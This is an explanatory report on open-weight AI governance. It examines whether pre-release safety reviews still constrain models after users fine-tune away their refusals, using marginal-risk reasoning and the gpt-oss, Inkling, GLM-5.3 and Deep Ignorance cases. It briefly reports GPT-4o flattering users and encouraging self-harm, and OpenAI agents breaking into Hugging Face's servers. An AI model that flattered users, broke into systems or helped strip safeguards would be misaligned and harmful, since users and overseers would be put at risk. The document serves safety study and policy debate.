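# Whether pre-release review constrains modified downstream use of released model weights

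## Released weights and the reviews that precede release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Before publishing the weights, a developer may test the model for dangerous abilities, let outside auditors examine it or submit it to a government for approval, all of which are forms of pre-release review. People who download the weights can change them, so the model they use may behave quite differently from the one that was reviewed. People working in AI governance disagree about how much the review still constrains the use of modified models.

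### What a download allows

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, and neither do most developers of the strongest models. People use such a closed model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The company can see requests, refuse them, close an account or quickly replace the model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs only suitable hardware and freely available software to run it. That person can work offline, inspect the model's internal activity, change the weights and give copies to others without the developer knowing.

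The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that never leave the company to models published with all their code and training data. Most models that people call "open source" fall in between, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. For pre-release review, the important distinction is whether users access the model through a company's servers or have their own copy of the weights.

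*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show that a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular host for AI models. A host can delete its own copy, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has saved the file or finds it elsewhere still has a working model. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to install it, and a person who wants the flaw has no reason to.

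### How people alter a model, and why filters do not follow it

The usual way to modify released weights is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning one for a narrow purpose can cost far less. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A derivative model is any model made by altering released weights, whether by fine-tuning, editing the weights directly, merging the model with another or compressing it to fit smaller machines. Many derivatives serve ordinary purposes such as legal drafting, medical note-taking or work in a minority language.

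Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. An attacker therefore only has to undo the refusal training, rather than teach the model chemistry or biology. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of training examples can be enough. Harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that fine-tuning, merging or compression can erode a model's protections while its performance on ordinary tasks stays intact, so a user may not notice the change.

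Closed models have a second line of defence in filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and they help against accidents and unskilled misuse, but someone running the model privately can leave them switched off. The developer also can't monitor private use, because it doesn't receive the requests. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. People running a downloaded model don't have accounts that its developer could ban. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API, and customers have used it to override refusals, but the company can still cut those customers off.

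### The worst model within reach

These facts give the question an exact form. Let M be the model that reviewers test, and let b be a budget: the money, skill, time and computing power that someone can spend on changing it. Write R(M, b) for the set of all models that a person could make from M within that budget. Let h(X) be a score for how much help model X gives with some harmful task. Leaving M alone costs nothing, so M itself belongs to the set, and therefore

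max h(X) over all X in R(M, b) ≥ h(M).

A reviewer who tests only the released model M learns how much harm M itself can do. To bound later harm, the reviewer needs an upper limit on the harm from the worst model that someone could make by modifying M within a budget b. A bigger budget puts more modified models within reach, so the worst case can only stay the same or rise as b grows. A finding that a model is "safe to release" therefore means little unless the reviewer states the budget it covers.

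Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, reach much the same position without the notation. They want developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible and to consider a range of variants instead of a single system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists pre-release tests that deliberately retrain a model for harm among its priorities.

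Choosing b is difficult. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers usually describe the attacker vaguely, and proposes that they specify six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would let outsiders compare reviews, but it would not settle which attacker to assume. The largest models need costly hardware to fine-tune or even to run, so probably only well-resourced groups could alter them. Once such a group publishes an altered model, however, an ordinary user only has to download it, which in effect puts the model in R(M, 0) for everyone. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable party willing to share its work, which may be far larger than a typical misuser's.

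A reviewer also cannot test every possible alteration. Each test tries only some of them, so the true worst case may be worse than the worst result found. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Marginal risk

A high worst case does not by itself settle whether a release does harm, because the same help may already be available elsewhere. Marginal risk is the worst case minus the best existing alternative:

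marginal risk = max h(X) over X in R(M, b) − A(b),

where A(b) is the score of the most useful thing that the same person could already obtain with budget b. An example with invented scores shows how the parts fit. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 for help with some dangerous laboratory task, a budget of $1,000, and a company that treats anything above 50 as dangerous.

| What the person uses (all scores invented) | Score |
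|---|---|
| M as released, with its refusals | 5 |
| Web search and textbooks | 30 |
| Best existing open-weight model, altered | 58 |
| M, altered | 62 |

A review of M alone finds a model less useful to an attacker than a search engine, yet the altered version of the same release is well over the danger line. Its marginal risk is 62 − 58 = 4, which a company might reasonably call small. That figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Measured against web search, the marginal risk would be 32. Measured against the rival model with its refusals still on, it would be even higher, but that comparison would be misleading because an attacker willing to alter M would alter the rival too.

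The idea of marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), and their version involves more than subtracting one risk from another. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the attacker, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of the risk open models add, consider how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In two trial analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts make images that had previously taken skill. The judgement about software flaws rests on the models of early 2024, and they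 expected such findings to change as models improved.

They also acknowledge that marginal risk is not a complete rule for release, since it does not weigh benefits and cannot cover threats nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk can accumulate. Once M is public, reviewers measure the next model against it. In the invented example, a successor scoring 66 would again add only 4 points, and ten such steps would add 40 without any single release looking serious.

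### Four routes from a decision to later use

A decision made before release can affect later users by determining whether the weights are published, what they contain, what legal terms apply to them, and when and to whom the developer releases them. These choices affect different parts of the formula.

If a developer withholds the weights, outsiders cannot modify them without stealing them first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this a strong defence against many downstream risks. It is the only certain defence, but it also gives up the benefits of openness. Developers mostly decide alone whether to release weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that no shared standard guides this decision, so the public has to take a company's word that its model was fit to release.

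Changing what the weights contain changes R(M, b) itself. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data, weaken the finished model in one field, or train it to resist later changes. If this works, the dangerous members of the set take more resources to reach, perhaps more than any plausible attacker will commit, and the protection depends on the size of that increase.

A licence does not change what users can technically do with released weights. It can forbid certain uses and give the developer a legal claim against a company that violates it, which matters to firms with legal staff and a reputation to protect. Kapoor and colleagues observe that such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

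Delaying public release doesn't change what people can do with the weights, but defenders who get a model some weeks early can repair weaknesses before attackers have it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares release options in a mathematical model. Immediate release with safeguards does best when misuse is moderate, a head start for defenders does best when misuse is higher, and lasting control of access does best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find a substitute. These results depend on assumed rates of misuse and substitution, which nobody knows well, but they do show that a delay achieves little if attackers can soon get something equivalent.

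### The case for and against open weights

Some research on the inner workings of models is impossible without the weights. Developers that keep their weights closed also regularly retire old models, which stops other scientists from repeating experiments on them. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient or client records to another company. Small firms and poorer countries can adapt models they could not afford to train. Open weights also bring competition among those who build on models, although Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they make the market in computing hardware less concentrated.

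Defence is the most contested benefit of released weights. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, the company used open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked the work as if it were an attack. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a broader case for open models in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict them. The signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models. They also argue that many independent testers find flaws that a few closed companies would miss.

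Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter within days. He accepts much of it, opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly with common materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which open ones run.

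The evidence of harm differs by field. Abusive imagery is already causing harm, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. For biological weapons, the argument rests on predictions and tests. In computer security, the sides disagree about whether attackers, who need only one flaw, gain more than defenders, who have better access to the systems under attack.

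### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues, 22 researchers from universities, safety institutes and companies including Hugging Face, set out 16 unsolved technical problems in this area. The problems cover the curation of training data, training that resists tampering, tests on altered models, staged release, and tracing where a model came from. The researchers start from the premise that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at most make harmful changes sufficiently laborious.

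They also read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned curating data for safety, some in only a few sentences. None mentioned staged release, tracing or training to resist tampering. Companies may have taken steps they did not report, and practice has changed since. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave vetted security partners its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 before publishing the weights, though Z.AI co-wrote that account. Only the report on OpenAI's gpt-oss included tests of deliberately altered versions, which are the tests that bear most directly on R(M, b).

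## How gpt-oss and Inkling were tested with safeguards removed

Two American companies have described how they removed a model's refusals before release and tested the modified model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab did it with a much larger model, Inkling, in July 2026. Both concluded that publishing the weights would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. OpenAI tried to cover far more of R(M, b), the set of models that someone with budget b could make from the release, than Thinking Machines Lab did.

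### What a test of the released version misses

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much danger reviewers overlook when they test a model only with its refusals intact. The researchers, at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, studied five sizes each of two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

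The researchers wanted to separate what a model knows from what it will answer. For knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but track abilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. For willingness, they assembled more than 1,100 openly harmful requests and counted how often each model complied. They then multiplied the two results:

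effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the value of this product after someone removes the safeguards, minus its value before.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while altered models complied with up to 95%. If compliance went from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The increase grows with model size because larger models have more knowledge to provide once they stop refusing.

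A reviewer who tested only the original models would have seen almost none of this. Their product stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size, except for a 70-billion-weight Llama model that complied more readily than the rest. Refusals improved as knowledge grew, so the large models looked no more dangerous than the small ones.

The exact figures need some caution because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and a model that does well on harmless exam questions may still give poor answers to a real attacker. Both families also had ordinary refusal training, so the results don't show how wide the gap would be for a model built to resist alteration. A reviewer can't assume that alteration breaks a model. One of the two removal methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but larger models lost less, and the other method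 had little effect on quality.

Dombrowski and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

### The adversary OpenAI assumed

OpenAI's review of gpt-oss included tests with safeguards removed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions. They specified a technically skilled group of attackers with strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They assumed that this group could not build a comparable model from scratch but could afford extensive further training. Few misusers have such resources, so this is a generous choice of b.

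The researchers then fine-tuned the model as such a group might, using OpenAI's own training system. They called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and distinguished two kinds. Anti-refusal training rewards the model for answering requests it would otherwise decline. Capability training tries to make the model better at a dangerous subject, using specialist material and tools such as a web browser. Both relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Anti-refusal training reduced refusal rates on unsafe requests to near 0% and left general scientific ability intact. OpenAI described the methods only in outline and did not publish the altered weights.

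Wallace and colleagues compared the results with a fixed danger threshold and with other models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so an altered gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would presumably be below High too. To estimate how much risk releasing gpt-oss would add, they also compared it with three leading open-weight models from China, namely DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They tested biology and cybersecurity but not the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because they considered gpt-oss far from High there.

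### Biology results

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material. They also trained it to search the web, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. They then ran four tests, most of which used harmless questions to stand in for difficult steps in dangerous work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a technical summary released with the weights, gives some of the expert scores used for comparison.

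| Test | What it measures | Expert score | gpt-oss after MFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | Above 63%, below 80%; one point above o3 |
| Long-form questions | Planning across the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts, below o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below experts and o3 |
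| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below experts and o3 |

The alteration made the clearest difference on the long-form questions, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer and the altered version outscored the experts. But the model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning.

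The comparison with open-weight rivals was closer. The altered gpt-oss roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly beat DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, came within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long-form questions and clearly beat them on TroubleshootingBench. On four further tests run with help from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI's follow-up found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, so other companies' releases had removed part of its lead before the review ended.

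OpenAI used prompts to get round the rival models' refusals but did not fine-tune those models for harm, as it did gpt-oss and as a real attacker could. This understates A(b), the best help already available to someone with the same budget, and so overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. On the other hand, OpenAI may not have found the worst version of gpt-oss, because its training sets were small, its tools were fairly simple, and it did not restore the biology documents it had filtered out. The marginal-risk figure is therefore one underestimate subtracted from another. Wallace and colleagues expect that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, which would make the estimate a cautious one, though they warn that the results are noisy.

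Wallace and colleagues also checked whether changes to the original training data had limited gpt-oss's abilities in biology. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The closed model o4-mini, which had similar general abilities, had not had its data cut this way. After similar anti-refusal training, the two models performed about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker may gain little by adding such data back. The result is weaker evidence about removing hazardous documents altogether, which other researchers have tried with more success, because a model can still learn a fact from the half of the data that remains.

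### Cybersecurity results

The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and tested it on a separate professional-level set. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. The tests also included five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an attacker has to combine many steps. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them.

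MFT achieved less here partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much, and in 74% of attempts the fine-tuned model never tried to browse. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. A well-funded group searching public code on its own machines might manage that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

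The verdict on cybersecurity thus depended more on the model's limited skill at long tasks than on any safeguard. Developers were working hard to improve that skill for commercial reasons.

### METR's review and its limits

OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It declined, for example, to rerun every test with the model making several attempts and keeping the best, because it expected little further gain.

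METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. Some changes noticeably improved the evidence. For instance, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. METR had pressed for this because o3 already beat the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using, which seemed to make the ProtocolQA result important.

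METR also asked what score would make a model High. OpenAI said that it makes a holistic judgement and has "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but it did not publish them or share them with METR. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reported that every model it tested scored between 63% and 80%, and both figures describe expert performance. An outsider who doesn't know which figure is the threshold cannot check whether the model passed.

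OpenAI would consider only recommendations from the review that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

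### Chains of modification

OpenAI's threat model did not cover someone with more resources than its assumed attacker improving gpt-oss, deliberately or by accident, and METR was not asked to consider what might happen in that case. METR's hypothetical example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

Suppose the start-up spends B turning M into M₁ and publishes M₁. Anyone with a budget b can now reach R(M₁, b), and the most dangerous model in that set may be the product of B + b in spending, although the person using it paid only b. To use invented figures, a company might spend $20 million training a model to help design drugs, and a stranger might then spend $200 removing its refusals. The stranger would have a model that benefited from $20 million of specialist training. Neither resembles the attacker OpenAI imagined,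 a single group with both the means and the intent, because the company had no wish to harm anyone and the stranger had no money or laboratory data.

If three firms in turn each spent $5 million improving the previous firm's published model, none would exceed OpenAI's seven-figure limit, but the third model would reflect $15 million of work. OpenAI also lists its small and incomplete biology and cybersecurity training sets as a limitation, which makes this more worrying because a specialised firm would probably have better data.

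In OpenAI's defence, it assumed an attacker with a larger budget than almost any plausible misuser, and Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous ability could arise as a by-product of ordinary scientific training. A start-up that retrained gpt-oss once on a modest budget would therefore fall roughly within what they tested. But a pre-release review can't cover later work of unknown size. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever training data, methods or tools change materially. In a chain of modifications, someone other than the original developer makes those changes, so that person or a host has to run the new tests.

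### How Thinking Machines reviewed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even a compressed copy of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, too much for ordinary computers. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a compressed version of the smaller model that can run on a single high-end data-centre processor.

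Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. The company ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself. They found no ability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where relevant, they also found no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

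In the third part, a fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines assumed that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. It trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests of weapons-related and cyber abilities on them. The variants gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' test supports a narrower conclusion than OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines describes training that removed refusals, similar to OpenAI's anti-refusal step, but doesn't describe any attempt to make the model better at biology or hacking. It also didn't publish an attacker budget, scores for the altered variants or the names of the models it compared them with. The result covers someone who wants Inkling's existing knowledge without the refusals, but doesn't show what capabilities a well-funded team could add.

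The model card offers some indirect support, since it shows that stronger general-purpose models were already available to download. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, while Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Inkling scored 87.2% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 91.1%. The card also reports that Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but by the company's own premise that score applies only until someone changes the weights.

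Thinking Machines considered low scores insufficient on their own, so it also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. A release can lower the budget needed to reach the highest score without raising that score.

### The proposal to widen access in stages

For more capable models, the company proposes to open access gradually. It might first give a small group access through an API, then open the model to the general public under monitoring, and release the weights last, if at all. Before releasing the weights, it could let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on its servers to build protective tools, and let vetted safety researchers inspect the model's internal workings. At each step the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

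Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt the model while the provider keeps control of access. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more misuse than an ordinary API, though less than downloadable weights. The company sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this intermediate stage. The stage could still be useful, because it would let a provider observe harmful modifications before they become irreversible.

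Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without answers, outsiders can't tell whether a given release followed the plan. The company says it will publish a more detailed framework.

### Small additions and a rising total

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both argued that a release is acceptable if it adds little to what people can already obtain. OpenAI also applied a fixed limit, finding that gpt-oss fell below its High threshold. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison with existing models.

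Small increases can still add up, and an example with invented scores shows which rules would stop them. Five companies release models in turn, each under a rule that an altered version may score at most 5 points above the best altered model already available. They all think serious harm becomes likely at a score of 50, and the best existing model scores 30.

| Release | Best model before | New model | Added by this release | Total added since the start |
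|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| Company B | 34 | 38 | 4 | 8 |
| Company C | 38 | 43 | 5 | 13 |
| Company D | 43 | 47 | 4 | 17 |
| Company E | 47 | 52 | 5 | 22 |

Every release passes, but the fifth takes the public past the danger level. If each release may add up to m points, n releases may add up to n × m, and the rule doesn't limit n. A cap of 15 points above the original 30 would have stopped Company D, and a fixed ceiling of 50 would have stopped Company E.

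The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects more strongly, arguing that developers of open-weight models should never make a release depend on a comparison with earlier open releases. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the numbers in the second column of the table can only go up.

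Developers can reasonably reply that Company D cannot undo what Companies A, B and C have done. If it withholds its model, attackers still have one that scores 43, and researchers, hospitals and defenders lose the benefits of a better one. Thinking Machines made a similar argument, that defenders were already dealing with models at or above Inkling's level. Tse and colleagues add that the danger level can rise if software makers repair flaws faster or DNA suppliers screen their orders, because society can then withstand more capable models. They want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically so that the threshold reflects changes in either direction.

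The reply is strongest for a release that adds nothing. If one model already scores 43, releasing any number of models that score 40 does not raise the maximum, though one that is much cheaper or easier to use could still make a difference. Thinking Machines makes roughly this claim about Inkling. The reply is weaker for a release that adds a little, because that release becomes part of the next company's baseline, and OpenAI thought gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of releases gradually reaches High or beyond. A fixed limit would guard against that, but only if developers stated it publicly and competitors also observed it.

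### How far open models have moved since 2025

The comparison models from OpenAI's review are now well behind newer open-weight models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, even though CAISI had not removed any of the model's safeguards.

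The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 on compromising a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. The institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

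Within weeks of Inkling's release, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went further in hacking tests. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports those figures and a separate study by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The scenarios also differ from OpenAI's 2025 ranges, so the results don't show exactly how much has changed, but in 2025 neither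 o3 nor a gpt-oss trained specifically for hacking finished any range without hints.

Attackers could make use of GLM-5.3 without fine-tuning it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Estimates of how far it trails the best closed models range from about four months, according to CAISI's parent agency, to six or seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Even if the lag stays constant, open models will become more capable as closed models improve.

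Public evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Nobody has published results from running OpenAI's four biology tests on a maliciously fine-tuned GLM-5.3, so the size of any change since 2025 is uncertain. The consequence is clearer in cybersecurity, where a company that applied the marginal-risk test today could publish a model as capable as GLM-5.3 and report that it added nothing, although the same model would have been a very large step in August 2025.

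## Deep Ignorance and Evo 2, trained without hazardous data

OpenAI and Thinking Machines could expose their models' knowledge by removing the refusals, because it was still in the weights. A developer can instead leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge then has to find suitable material and train the model on it. How much protection this gives depends on how much effort that takes. Researchers have measured this effort for language models trained without certain biology texts, and for Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded the viruses that infect people.

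### Why missing knowledge should outlast a refusal

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training comes later and changes the model much less. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact, which is why a little more fine-tuning can expose them again.

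Suppose a harmful task depends on a thousand separate facts. If a model has learned them all but is trained to refuse, an attacker only has to remove the refusals, using training examples that need not contain any of the facts. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker has to supply them, and learning one rarely reveals the next. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could also exploit data filtering, states more generally that information absent from pretraining has to come from later training or from text supplied with the request.

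This reasoning also suggests that filtering should give little protection if the model can infer the missing facts from a pattern in a few examples, if the user can paste them into the prompt, or if the harmful behaviour doesn't depend on special knowledge.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test on language models. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, varying which documents the filter removed from the training data. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

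The filter had two stages. First, a program checked each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms (about 92% of the main training documents) stayed in the training data without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text contained proxy knowledge. A probability of just over 1% was enough for a document to be removed.

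The keyword list alone caught 98% of the proxy documents in a test set that included ordinary web pages, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier restored many of those harmless documents with little computation, since it ran only on the flagged ones. Running both stages on all the training data added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

Of the two main filtered models, the "strong filter" model used keywords alone, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final phase richer in scientific and instructional text. The "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the final phase the classifier reviewed flagged documents, which reduced the share of documents removed to 4.96%. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). To reach that total,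 the filtered models repeated a little of their remaining data.

### What the filtered models knew

To measure proxy knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues started from WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions written by specialists. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. For a second version, with 1,076 questions, the team calculated which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without presenting the four options together. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

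| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden and somewhat better when they were shown, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering did no clear damage to scores on the general tests, which covered academic knowledge, common sense and reading. The weak-filter model's higher average comes mostly from a single reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

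The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored higher, with 64.6% on the multiple-choice version of the test. The experiment therefore shows only that a filter can cleanly remove a modest amount of knowledge. A leading model has far more to remove and may also be better at inferring missing facts from the remaining material.

### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

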